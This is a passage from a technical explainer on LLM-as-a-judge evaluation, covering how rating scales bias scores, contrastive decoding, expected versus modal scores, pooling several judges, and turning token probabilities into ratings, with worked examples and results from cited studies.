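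Some judges are also much more sensitive to the scale than others. Switching between the 0-to-5 and 0.74-to-1.48 scales moved 5% of Qwen3.7-Plus's ratings by more than 10 points, compared with 13% of GPT-5.4's and 99% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The language of the instructions also matters. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Korean instructions raised that share for the 0.74-to-1.48 scale from 29% to 54% on Arena-Hard, even though the answers were still in English.

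### Shifting the scale, and a repair

A scale can cause trouble even when it keeps the same number of levels and uses only small whole numbers. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small models rate the coherence of SummEval summaries on five levels, which the prompt numbered 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. The rank correlation with human ratings changed considerably:

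| Judge | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

Preferred numbers are again at least part of the reason. On the 2-to-6 scale, the Llama models gave a 4 to most summaries, while the smaller Qwen models tended to give a 2. Because models of one family share such habits, Fujinuma used a small model to correct a larger one, a technique called contrastive decoding. Both models compute a probability for each possible rating token, and the software picks the rating with the highest value of

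$$\log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}$$

where $\lambda$ controls the strength of the correction. For example, suppose the main model gives "3" a probability of 0.40 and "4" a probability of 0.35, and the small model gives them 0.60 and 0.15. Without the correction, the rating is 3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value is about −0.66 for "3" and −0.10 for "4", so the rating becomes 4. The small model's strong preference for "3" counts as evidence that the main model's slight preference for it is just habit.

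For Qwen 14B, the correction raised the average correlation over the four ranges from 0.392 to 0.438, a relative gain of 11.7%. Most of the gain came from the two ranges where the model had been worst, and the correlation on the 1-to-5 range barely changed. The method needs the small model to be a poor judge. The 3B model that Fujinuma used with Qwen had about zero correlation with human ratings, so subtracting its preferences removed the habit and very little real judgment. With the 7B model in its place, the correlation on the 1-to-5 range dropped to 0.282, far below the 0.468 that the 14B model reached alone.

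The repair is also fairly demanding, and one can often avoid the problem by choosing another range. It requires the rating probabilities of two related models, and Fujinuma used human ratings for a tenth of the articles to tune it. The largest model in the experiments had 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a leading model of 2026 would gain.

### Is any scale best?

No single scale seems to be best in general. The 0-to-5 scale did best overall in Li and colleagues' comparison but was beaten on MT-Bench and STS-B, and Fujinuma's two main judges did best with different ranges. The results do support avoiding ranges with unusual endpoints and describing in words what earns at least the highest and lowest ratings. It makes more sense to choose a scale by trying two or three ordinary ones on a sample of human-rated texts from the intended task than to rely on an average over other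 people's tasks.

The choice of scale affects scores more than it affects rankings. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate answers from eight models on six scales. On Arena-Hard, the two narrowest scales lowered the average score by more than 9 points, but the order of the eight models was the same on every scale. Two systems that a judge rated on the same scale can therefore usually be compared, even if the scale is a poor one. If the scale changed between last year's evaluation and this year's, a 9-point drop could come entirely from that change. Rating last year's outputs again on the new scale would show whether it did.

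## The expected score: averaging over the ratings a judge might give

G-Eval's score is an average of all the ratings the judge might give, each weighted by its probability. Liu and colleagues wanted to fix two problems with printed ratings. On some tasks, judges give most texts the same rating, such as 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, so the ratings vary little and correlate poorly with people's. Judges also usually give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts of different quality get the same score.

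If the scale has the ratings $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the judge gives rating $s_i$ a probability of $p(s_i)$, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose a judge rates the coherence of two summaries, with these probabilities:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Modal score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.35 |
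| Summary B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 3 | 2.70 |

A judge that prints its most probable rating gives both summaries a 3. The expected score of A is 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.35, and that of B is 2.70. They differ mainly because the judge's second most likely rating is 4 for A and 2 for B. The football summary with the wrong man on the pitch gets a coherence score of 2.59 in the diagram that introduces G-Eval.

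For a yes-or-no criterion, with yes worth 1 and no worth 0, the formula simply gives the probability of "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of judges that check reasoning, describes a printed verdict as a one-bit version of this probability, with so many ties that it loses most of the information about which answers are more likely to be right. On a list of weighted requirements like HealthBench's, a criterion worth 8 points that a reply meets with probability 0.4 would add 3.2 points instead of 0. (HealthBench itself counts only plain verdicts.)

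### Why the mean?

Averaging is one of the ways to turn a set of probabilities into a single score. The argument for averaging depends on three assumptions: the probabilities represent a belief about the right rating, the penalty for an error is the square of its size, and the steps between ratings are equal.

Given these assumptions, the proof is short. Let $Y$ be the right rating, which equals $s_i$ with probability $p(s_i)$. Let $\mu$ be the expected score and $a$ the number we decide to report. The expected squared error is then

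$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-a)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-\mu)^2] + (\mu-a)^2$$

because the cross term, $2(\mu-a)\,\mathbb{E}[Y-\mu]$, is zero. Our choice of $a$ has no effect on the first term, and the second is zero only when $a = \mu$. So the best number to report is the expected score.

Other ways of penalizing errors lead to other scores. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best score is the median. Raising $a$ slightly increases the error for every rating at or below $a$ and reduces it for every rating above, so the expected error falls as long as more than half of the probability lies above $a$. If all errors are equally bad, however large, the best score is the most probable rating, the modal score.

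Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, set out these rules and illustrate them with a product review that reads "This keybord is suitable for fast typers". A model has to predict how many stars the reviewer gave. It gives one star a probability of 0.3, three stars 0.3 and five stars 0.4. The costs of the three possible predictions follow from these numbers:

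| Prediction | Chance of any error | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 0.60 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| 3 (median) | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2.76 |

The mode is best in the first column but does badly in the other two. Printing the most probable rating therefore makes sense only if giving five stars to a one-star product is no worse than giving it two.

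Most people who use judges care more about ranking candidates correctly than about predicting a rating. The expected score is also best for this, provided that the penalty for misordering two candidates is the difference between their right ratings. Let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be the right ratings of two candidates. Ranking A first incurs a penalty of $Y_B - Y_A$ if B is better and none otherwise, and ranking B first incurs a penalty of $Y_A - Y_B$ if A is better and none otherwise. The expected penalty for ranking A first minus the expected penalty for ranking B first is $\mathbb{E}[Y_B] - \mathbb{E}[Y_A]$, so ranking A first has the lower expected penalty exactly when A has the higher expected score. Lukasik and colleagues take the general form of this result from earlier work on ranking.

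However, if all misordered pairs are equally bad, the candidate more likely to be better should come first, and that isn't always the one with the higher mean. Suppose one candidate certainly deserves a 3, and another deserves a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. The second has a lower expected score, 2.8, but a 60% chance of being better.

### Do the assumptions hold?

A judge's probabilities are not guaranteed to match how likely each rating is to be right. Lukasik and colleagues argue that a model's probabilities can reasonably be treated as the true ones, because a model trained to predict the next token minimizes its training loss by matching the true frequencies. This is fairly convincing for star ratings, since the web has many starred reviews, but less so for a judge. Few texts in the training data look like G-Eval's form, and developers train chat models further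 in ways that needn't preserve the frequencies. Even on reviews and similar tasks, Lukasik and colleagues found it useful to sharpen the probabilities before averaging, which would be unnecessary if the probabilities were accurate.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) states that the expected score is the best prediction of a text's human rating only if the judge is calibrated. The best prediction is the average human rating of all the texts to which the judge gives the same probabilities, and a calibrated judge's expected score equals that average. Ranking texts requires less, since a judge whose expected scores are all half a point too high still puts them in the right order.

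Some of the probability clearly comes from a habit of choosing multiples of five. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o rated chat replies from 1 to 99 after a short explanation. It gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036, and each adjacent number only 0.002. It's hard to believe that a reply is eighteen times as likely to deserve a 70 as a 71.

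When a judge favours one rating, the mean can still separate texts that the mode scores the same. Suppose a judge always puts 0.6 of its probability on "3", and only the other 0.4 depends on the text. It puts that 0.4 on "4" for a text that deserves a 4, and on "2" for a text that deserves a 2. The modal score is 3 both times, while the expected scores are 3.4 and 2.6. The preference for "3" pulls both expected scores towards 3 but leaves them in the right order. Real preferences are unlikely to be this regular, so the order won't always be preserved. Still, this is probably a large part of how averaging deals with the bunched ratings that Liu and colleagues complained about.

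Squared error is also a questionable measure of how bad a mistake is. It treats a score that is two points too high the same as one that is two points too low, and for a reply about kettles and bleach these are very different mistakes. Suppose a reply deserves a 5 with probability 0.7, a 4 with probability 0.2 and a 1 with probability 0.1, because the judge isn't sure whether the advice is dangerous. Its expected score is 4.4. A duller reply that deserves a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3 has an expected score of 4.3, so it ranks below the reply that has a one in ten chance of being dangerous.

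Wang, Zhang and Choi tested two scores that are more cautious. One is the first percentile, which gives a text a low score if there is even a 1% chance that it deserves one. The kettle reply would get a 1 and the dull reply a 4. The other is a risk-averse mean, which subtracts a penalty for possible ratings below the mean:

$$\mu - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu - Y,\, 0)^2\big]}$$

The penalty is about 1.09 for the risky reply and about 0.25 for the dull one. Their scores become 3.31 and 4.05, so the dull reply now ranks higher.

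The assumption of equal steps is the easiest to break. In the kettle example's rubric, going from a minor error (3) to a major one (2) is surely a bigger step than going from complete (5) to slightly incomplete (4). Suppose the ratings 1 to 5 are worth 0, 1, 4, 4.5 and 5. A reply that certainly deserves a 3 is then worth 4, and a reply that is equally likely to deserve a 2 or a 5 is worth 3. Averaging the plain ratings instead gives them 3 and 3.5, which wrongly ranks the second reply higher.

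A simple fix is to replace the labels in the formula with the real values, though someone has to choose those values. For many pairs, the choice doesn't change which one ranks higher. Respacing the values could not reverse the order of summaries A and B in the first table, for example, because at every level A is more likely than B to deserve at least that rating.

### A judge split between 1 and 5

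The expected score looks worst when a judge gives "1" and "5" a probability of 0.5 each, because the score is then 3, a rating to which the judge gives no probability. The kettle reply could plausibly produce such a split, since it is clear and complete but recommends bleach.

If the goal is to minimize squared error, 3 is still the best score to report. It is always wrong by two points, for a squared error of 4, whereas 1 or 5 is wrong by four points half the time, for an average squared error of 8. But a text that certainly deserves a 3 gets the same score. Anyone deciding whether to publish these texts would want to tell them apart, because one is mediocre and the other is either excellent or terrible. Reporting the probability-weighted standard deviation of the ratings alongside the mean would distinguish them, since it is 2 for the split judge and 0 for the certain one.

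Such splits seem to be rare on small scales. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how far each set of probabilities was from having a single peak. They calculated how much probability would have to be added to fill in the valleys, then divided that amount by the new total. Three ratings with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 need an extra 0.1 in the middle, which gives 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The judge split between 1 and 5 would have a value of 0.6. On a nine-point scale, the averages for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were between 0 and 0.04, though a few cases could still be badly split. On a 99-point scale, the values were 0.36 to 0.44, but the peaks mostly reflect the habit of choosing multiples of five.

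The spread of a judge's probabilities only weakly predicts whether people will disagree. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the spread of a judge's ratings and the spread of people's votes was between 0.14 and 0.24 when the judge rated one answer at a time.

### Averaging on SummEval

On SummEval, averaging raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4 and from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5. The correlation rose on all four criteria for both judges. The gain for GPT-3.5 is substantial, but the gain for GPT-4 is small enough that it might not appear on another set of summaries. Liu and colleagues had to estimate GPT-4's probabilities from 20 sampled ratings.

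For GPT-4, Kendall's coefficient fell, which Liu and colleagues blame on ties, as mentioned earlier. The common version, tau-b, can fall even when a judge breaks its ties better than chance. Suppose people put 100 pairs of summaries in order, and a judge separates 60 of them, 45 correctly and 15 incorrectly. Tau-b is then

$$\frac{45-15}{\sqrt{100 \times 60}} \approx 0.39$$

Now the judge reports expected scores, which also separate the 40 tied pairs, 23 correctly and 17 incorrectly. This is better than guessing, but tau-b falls to $(68-32)/100 = 0.36$. It would have risen only if at least 25 of the 40 had been correct, because tau-b in effect gives some credit for ties. Breaking the first judge's ties by coin toss would give a tau-b of about 0.30, which is lower than the 0.36 from expected scores.

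The same thing makes it harder for averaging to improve the coefficient when people tie two summaries, because separating such a pair adds nothing to the numerator but increases the number under the square root. GPT-3.5's extra distinctions must have been accurate enough to overcome this, since its Kendall coefficient rose slightly, from 0.317 to 0.320.

### Mean against mode in 120 comparisons

Wang, Zhang and Choi ran a much larger test with four judges: GPT-4o and three small models, one trained specifically for judging. The judges rated answers one at a time, rated two answers in one prompt, or picked the better of two, in each case with and without writing an explanation first. The test material was MT-Bench and the four categories of RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one answer is known to be better. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of the 120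 combinations of judge, rating method, explanation setting and test material. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the better answer, with a tie counting as half.

The largest gains came from small models that wrote an explanation before picking the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, using the expected score instead of the mode raised Mistral 7B from 51.5% to 73.5% and Prometheus 2 7B from 51.5% to 75.4%. The mode did little better than guessing there, probably because a verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie.

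When judges rated one answer at a time without an explanation, the mean beat the mode for all four. The accuracies in percent were:

| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

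Ties explain almost all of the expected score's gain over the mode. On the nine-point scale, the two answers had the same modal score in 17% of RewardBench pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. (On MT-Bench, the figures were 21% and 45%.) The mode's accuracy on tied pairs is 50% by definition, while the expected score was higher for the better answer in 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs and 69% of Llama's. An extra 22 points on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy, and an extra 19 points on 35% adds 6.7, close to the full gains of 4.0 and 7.1. On pairs without a tie, the mode was about as accurate as the expected score.

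Adding more levels to the scale doesn't by itself prevent ties. With 99 levels, GPT-4o's modal scores tied on 20% of RewardBench pairs, slightly more often than before, and Llama's tied on 24%, presumably because both models tend to give multiples of five. Rounding the expected score to a whole number on the same scale reduced ties to 3% for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama. Accuracy was 86.5% for GPT-4o and 78.5% for Llama, compared with 81.7% and 72.0% using the mode. So people who need whole-number scores can round the expected score and keep most of the benefit.

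The cautious scores did about as well as the mean. The risk-averse mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama's from 79.3% to 79.9%, and it changed accuracy on MT-Bench by 0.2 points or less. The first percentile gave Llama 79.2% on MT-Bench, well above the median's 73.9%, but it also tied on far fewer pairs (23% against 40%), so the gap is only weak evidence that caution helps. These benchmarks measure how often a judge agrees with a preference, with no extra penalty for approving something dangerous. The case for a cautious score is therefore stronger in settings such as medical advice than these small gains suggest.

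Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared two answers by the probability that the first would get a higher rating than the second, minus the probability of the reverse. This method uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't assume equal steps between them. Its accuracy was within half a point of the mean's for GPT-4o and Llama on both benchmarks. So assuming equal steps seems to do little harm in practice for general chat replies, and using the whole distribution matters much more than how one summarises it.

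Separating tied answers is useful only if the new order follows quality. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines judges that pick the best of several answers to a prompt. Rescaling a judge's scores in a way that keeps higher scores higher can't change which answer is highest, except where scores are tied. Adding other variables to the scores separated tied answers and improved the choices, but the pairwise ordering agreed less well with true quality. The expected score is more likely to break ties well because its extra detail comes from the judge's own assessment of the text, and the 72% and 69% above are direct evidence that it works.

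### Do stronger judges gain less?

The benefit of averaging seems to shrink as judges improve. GPT-4 gained less than GPT-3.5 on SummEval, and GPT-4o gained less than the small models in the table above. Lukasik and colleagues saw the same pattern when three sizes of Google's older PaLM-2 model rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Averaging over 16 samples cut the root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. They note that larger models sometimes concentrate their probability more, which makes the mean rating nearly the same as the most likely rating.

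The gains in ranking held up better than the gains in error size. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, the smallest PaLM-2 model went from 0.797 to 0.889 and the largest from 0.905 to 0.961. This would make sense if averaging helps mainly by separating ties, since even a good judge produces many ties when it prints whole numbers. None of these experiments used a leading model of 2026, and the gain for one could be smaller still. Averaging would be hard to justify for such a model if it took a lot of computation, but it takes almost none when the probabilities are already available.

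How much averaging helps also depends on how the judge is prompted. When GPT-4o rated two answers in one prompt, averaging improved its accuracy on RewardBench by less than half a point. When it ranked several answers at once, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate.

### TrustJudge: fewer contradictions

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for averaging, which is that it reduces contradictions in a judge's verdicts. For example, a judge may rate one answer 4 and another 3, then choose the second when comparing them directly.

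They prove that the mode can lose information that the mean keeps. Suppose the judge gives one answer a "3" with probability 0.9 and a "4" with probability 0.1, and another answer a "3" with probability 0.6 and a "4" with probability 0.4. Both have a modal score of 3, but their expected scores are 3.1 and 3.4. The proof is correct, but it shows only that such cases exist. The mean can also lose information that the mode keeps. If the judge gives a third answer a "2" with probability 0.2, a "3" with probability 0.2 and a "4" with probability 0.6, its expected score is 3.4, the same as the second answer's, but its modal score is 4 rather than 3.

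TrustJudge, the method, asks for ratings on a finer scale, such as 100 points, averages them and converts the result back. (Its published formula takes exponentials of the probabilities themselves, which on a five-point scale would turn a certain 5 into about 3.5. The software presumably uses their logarithms, which gives the ordinary average.) Wang, Song and colleagues tested it on about 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. These are the percentages of pairs in which a judge's ratings conflicted with its direct comparison:

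| Judge | Printed ratings | G-Eval-style average | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 23.2 | 22.6 |

The ordinary average accounts for between three quarters and nearly all of the improvement, and the finer scale adds a little. Here too, much of the improvement probably comes from breaking ties. Two equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so even picking a winner at random would remove half of these conflicts.

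A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Wang, Song and colleagues compared TrustJudge's scores and the printed ratings with scores that people had reviewed. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the reviewed score about half the time (45% to 57%, depending on the judge). This isn't surprising if the reviewed scores are whole numbers, because a printed rating can match one exactly and an average almost never does. Consistency also didn't improve on every kind of question. In a smaller test with three judges, conflicts fell overall, but on mathematics questions the printed ratings had slightly fewer conflicts than either kind of average.

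Averaging can also help with pairwise verdicts, where the usual precaution is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 of being better in one order and 0.4 in the other. Counting verdicts gives each answer one vote, so they tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives A 0.65, so A wins. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and ties allowed, Wang, Zhang and Choi found that averaging first raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. For GPT-4o, whose verdicts were more consistent, the gain was a percentage point or less.

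Wang, Song and colleagues found that combining the probabilities in this way also removed many logical contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or calling A equal to B and B equal to C but A not equal to C. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of five-answer groups with a contradiction fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Most of the original contradictions involved ties.

### Pooling several judges

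Averaging within one judge suggests averaging across several, and there are two ways to do it. One can compute each judge's expected score and average the scores, or combine the judges' probabilities first and compute one expected score from the result. JudgeMoE takes the second approach. For each rating $k$, it combines the probabilities $p_k^{(j)}$ from the different judges $j$ into

$$q_k \propto \prod_j \left(p_k^{(j)}\right)^{\alpha_j / T}$$

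and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weights $\alpha_j$ say how much to trust each judge on this particular text, and a small neural network trained on human ratings sets them. The temperature $T$, which Liu, James and colleagues set to 0.7, sharpens the result.

If two equally weighted judges use a 1-to-3 scale, with $T = 1$ for simplicity, one might give the ratings probabilities of 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81, while the other gives each rating a probability of 1/3. Their expected scores are 2.8 and 2, which average to 2.4. Pooling the probabilities first gives 2.56, because a judge that spreads its probability evenly has less influence on the result. We couldn't tell from the expected scores alone that the second judge gave every rating the same probability.

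In the main test, Liu, James and colleagues used six judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters on five datasets, each with two rating scales. The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383 for JudgeMoE and 0.304 for the same judges pooled with equal weights, a clear difference. The best single judge on each dataset and scale averaged 0.341, which was within the margin of error of JudgeMoE's result. After they added six more combinations of dataset and scale, JudgeMoE's lead over the best single judge was 0.039 and statistically significant, though it did better in only 12 of the 16 cases. Both sides had an advantage in this comparison, because JudgeMoE learned from human ratings, unlike the single judges, and the researchers picked the best single judge for each case with hindsight.

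To test how much of this comes from using full distributions, Liu, James and colleagues trained versions given less of each judge's output. The average correlation was 0.263 with only the modal scores, 0.310 with only the expected scores, and 0.367 with both. Adding further summaries of the probabilities, such as how spread out they were, raised it to 0.378, but that gain was not statistically significant. It is worth storing both scores, since they work better together than either does alone and neither can be worked out from the other.

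Adding judges has limited value because they tend to make the same mistakes. Across the main test, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of about 0.78. If $m$ judges have equally large errors with correlation $\rho$ between each pair, averaging their scores multiplies the variance of the error by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

With $\rho = 0.78$, six judges reduce it by about 18%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 22%.

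When probabilities are multiplied, one bad judge can also nearly rule out a rating that all the others support by giving it a probability near zero. On a set of translations rated from 1 to 5, the equally weighted pool of six judges had almost exactly zero correlation with human ratings, while the best single judge reached 0.141. JudgeMoE's learned weights raised the pool's correlation only to 0.038. Keeping just the two judges that did best on separate validation data and retraining the weights raised it to 0.165.

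## Getting rating probabilities from a model

Computing the expected score requires a probability for every rating, but a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. Several tokens can express the same rating, one rating can take several tokens, and a service may return probabilities for only some tokens. Mistakes in converting token probabilities to rating probabilities are easy to miss because the result still looks like a plausible score.

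### From tokens to a score

Suppose a judge rates coherence from 1 to 5. The first step is to make the rating appear at a predictable place in the reply. G-Eval does this by ending its form with "Coherence:". People who run a model themselves can also write the beginning of its reply. When Wang, Zhang and Choi wanted no explanation from their three small judges, they began each reply with words such as "Rating A:" and had the judge continue with a single token. If the judge explains first, a fixed closing phrase can lead into the rating. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) trained judges to end every explanation with "So the overall score is".

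The second step is to find the rating's position, because an explanation can contain digits that aren't ratings. An explanation of the football summary, for example, might mention the 0-0 draw. When the prompt set no exact format, Wang, Zhang and Choi took the last position at which rating tokens had more than half of the probability. This works if the judge stops after its rating, but if it writes "4 out of 5", the rule would probably pick the 5.

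The third step is to collect every token that expresses each rating. Many vocabularies have one token for "4" and another for "4" with a space before it. Suppose the probabilities at the rating's position are as follows. (A service that returns logprobs might give −0.87 for the first token, and $e^{-0.87}$ is about 0.42.)

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "4" | 0.42 |
| "3" | 0.25 |
| "4" after a space | 0.10 |
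| "5" | 0.08 |
| "The" | 0.06 |
| "3" after a space | 0.04 |
| All others | 0.05 |

The last step is to add up the probabilities for each rating, rescale the sums to total 1, and average. Rating 3 gets 0.29, rating 4 gets 0.52 and rating 5 gets 0.08, which makes 0.89 in all. If $q(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ and $V_i$ is the set of tokens that express rating $s_i$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i \sum_{t \in V_i} q(t)}{\sum_i \sum_{t \in V_i} q(t)} = \frac{3 \times 0.29 + 4 \times 0.52 + 5 \times 0.08}{0.89} \approx 3.76$$

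The division makes the score the average rating in the cases where the judge gives a rating. Without it, the score would be 3.35, because the remaining 0.11 of probability would count as a rating of zero.

Software that matches tokens too loosely can count the wrong ones. *Auditing the Judge*, which uses the same sum-and-rescale rule for yes-or-no verdicts, reports that 765 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 pass a naive test for words starting with "no", including "not" and "November". Switching to exact matching changed the chance that a right answer scored above a wrong one by at most about 0.001, presumably because the stray tokens had almost no probability at that position. Loose matching is riskier with numbers, since a test for tokens starting with "1" would also match "10".

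### Missing tokens and split numbers

Commercial services that return token probabilities typically give only the 20 most probable tokens, according to *Auditing the Judge*. The missing probability limits how far this can distort the score. Let $P$ be the probability on the rating tokens in the list, $\mu$ the score calculated from them, and $m$ the total probability of all the tokens that the service left out. At worst, all of $m$ belongs to the rating furthest from $\mu$. The error is therefore at most

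$$\frac{m}{P+m} \times \max(\mu - s_{\min},\ s_{\max} - \mu)$$

If the service had returned only the tokens in the table above, $m$ would be 0.05 and the error would be at most $0.05/0.94 \times 2.76$, or about 0.15. The actual error would almost certainly be much smaller, because it reaches 0.15 only if all the missing probability is on tokens that express a rating of 1.

*Auditing the Judge* found the limit harmless for yes-or-no verdicts. Keeping only the top 20 tokens changed the same measure of ranking by less than 0.0001 in all six combinations of model and dataset. At most 7 of 4,883 answers had neither verdict in the top 20, and four of the six combinations had no such answers.

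Twenty tokens can't cover a scale with 100 levels. If the listed ratings have a total probability of 0.90 and average 80 on a 0-to-100 scale, the missing 0.10 could in theory lower the score by up to 8 points. Truncation also removes the least likely ratings, which a cautious score depends on. If more than 1% of the probability is missing, we can't always determine the first percentile.

Two-digit ratings cause a larger error. Some vocabularies contain "10" as a single token, but others split it into "1" and "0", so a first token of "1" could begin a rating of 1 or 10. Suppose a judge on a 1-to-10 scale gives "1" a probability of 0.3, "8" 0.3 and "9" 0.4. Counting "1" as a rating of 1 gives a score of 6.3. But if "0" follows "1" nine times out of ten, then 10 has a probability of 0.27 and 1 only 0.03, and the correct score is 8.73. The error is largest for the best texts because they are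 the ones rated 10.

One can fix this by adding "1" to the prompt and asking the model for the next token's probabilities, but that requires a second call. A scale that ends at 9 is simpler. For wider scales, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, a method for training judges, suggest converting the training labels to a range of 0 to 9 and converting the judge's averages back afterwards. This loses little detail because an average can fall between whole numbers, such as 7.4.

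### When the next token isn't a rating

Sometimes most of the probability is on words such as "The" or "I", because the judge is about to write an explanation or a refusal. The formula still gives a score: if "1" has a probability of 0.04 and "5" has 0.01, the score is 1.8, based on only 5% of the distribution. The rating the judge would have given after an explanation might be quite different.

A minimum for the total probability on ratings prevents this, but the software then needs a rule for texts that fall below it. When Wang, Zhang and Choi found no position where rating tokens had more than half the probability, they gave the text the lowest score, 1. This treats the judge's failure as a fault in the text. If it happened to 5% of texts that would otherwise have averaged 4, the overall average would fall by 0.15. *Auditing the Judge* instead assigns 0.5 when neither "yes" nor "no" appears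 among the returned tokens, which is less harsh but still an invented score. It seems better to leave such texts out, report how many there were, and check whether they have something in common. If one system's replies make the judge refuse more often than another's, leaving them out could still bias the comparison.

### Sampling when probabilities aren't available

*Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly three levels of access to a model. Someone with the model's weights can read all of its internal values, some services return the final token probabilities, and others return only text. With only text, one can instead ask for the rating many times at temperature 1 and average the answers, as G-Eval does with 20 ratings from GPT-4.

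The average of $n$ independent ratings has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judge's ratings for that text. If $\sigma$ is 0.8, then 20 samples give a standard error of about 0.18. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.25, so 20 samples of each summary aren't enough to reliably distinguish a true expected score of 3.4 from one of 3.5. Reducing the standard error of one summary's average to 0.05 would take 256 samples.

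The importance of this sampling error depends on how the scores are used. In an average over 100 summaries, it shrinks to 0.018 and is usually negligible. For ranking individual texts, suppose their true expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 samples per text, the error of 0.18 multiplies the judge's Pearson correlation with people by about 0.94. With a single sample, the factor is about 0.53, so averaging 20 samples recovers most of the correlation lost by sampling only one rating.

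Sampling is much worse at finding unlikely ratings. If the judge gives a rating of 1 a probability of 1%, a set of 20 samples will contain no 1s 82% of the time.

The temperature also has to be right, because a lower one hides part of the judge's uncertainty. Users can't always set it. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used seven language models as judges, five of them from 2026. Three accepted no temperature setting, so the researchers had to use the provider's default, and two required hidden reasoning before the answer.

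### Reasoning before the rating

If a judge reasons before it rates, the token probabilities at the end describe only what it would say after that particular line of reasoning. Another run might reason differently and reach another rating. The full distribution for a text $x$ is an average over all the lines of reasoning $c$ that the judge might write:

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, c)$$

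Suppose the judge is scoring the reply that recommends bleach for cleaning a kettle, and half of the judge's explanations mention the danger. After those explanations, it gives a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 2 with probability 0.1. After the others, it gives a 4 with probability 0.9 and a 5 with probability 0.1. The standard deviation is only 0.3 in either case, so the score looks quite certain each time. Over all explanations, the expected score is 2.6 and the standard deviation is about 1.5. A single run would give an expected score of 1.1 or 4.1, without showing that the other was possible.

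Running the judge several times and averaging the expected scores reduces the variation caused by its reasoning. This is better than averaging printed ratings, but only slightly if most of the variation comes from the reasoning, as it does here. G-Eval's evaluation steps don't cause this variation because they are the same for every summary.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how much a short written explanation narrows the distribution of ratings. On their nine-point scale, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.8 to 0.5. The spread was smaller with an explanation in every case they report.

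The explanations also made most judges less accurate. This table sets the expected score's accuracies from the previous section, in percent, beside those with an explanation:

| Judge | RewardBench, no explanation | RewardBench, explanation | MT-Bench, no explanation | MT-Bench, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 87.4 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 78.7 |
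| Mistral 7B | 72.1 | 63.8 | 74.0 | 62.6 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2 | 64.6 | 81.6 | 72.1 |

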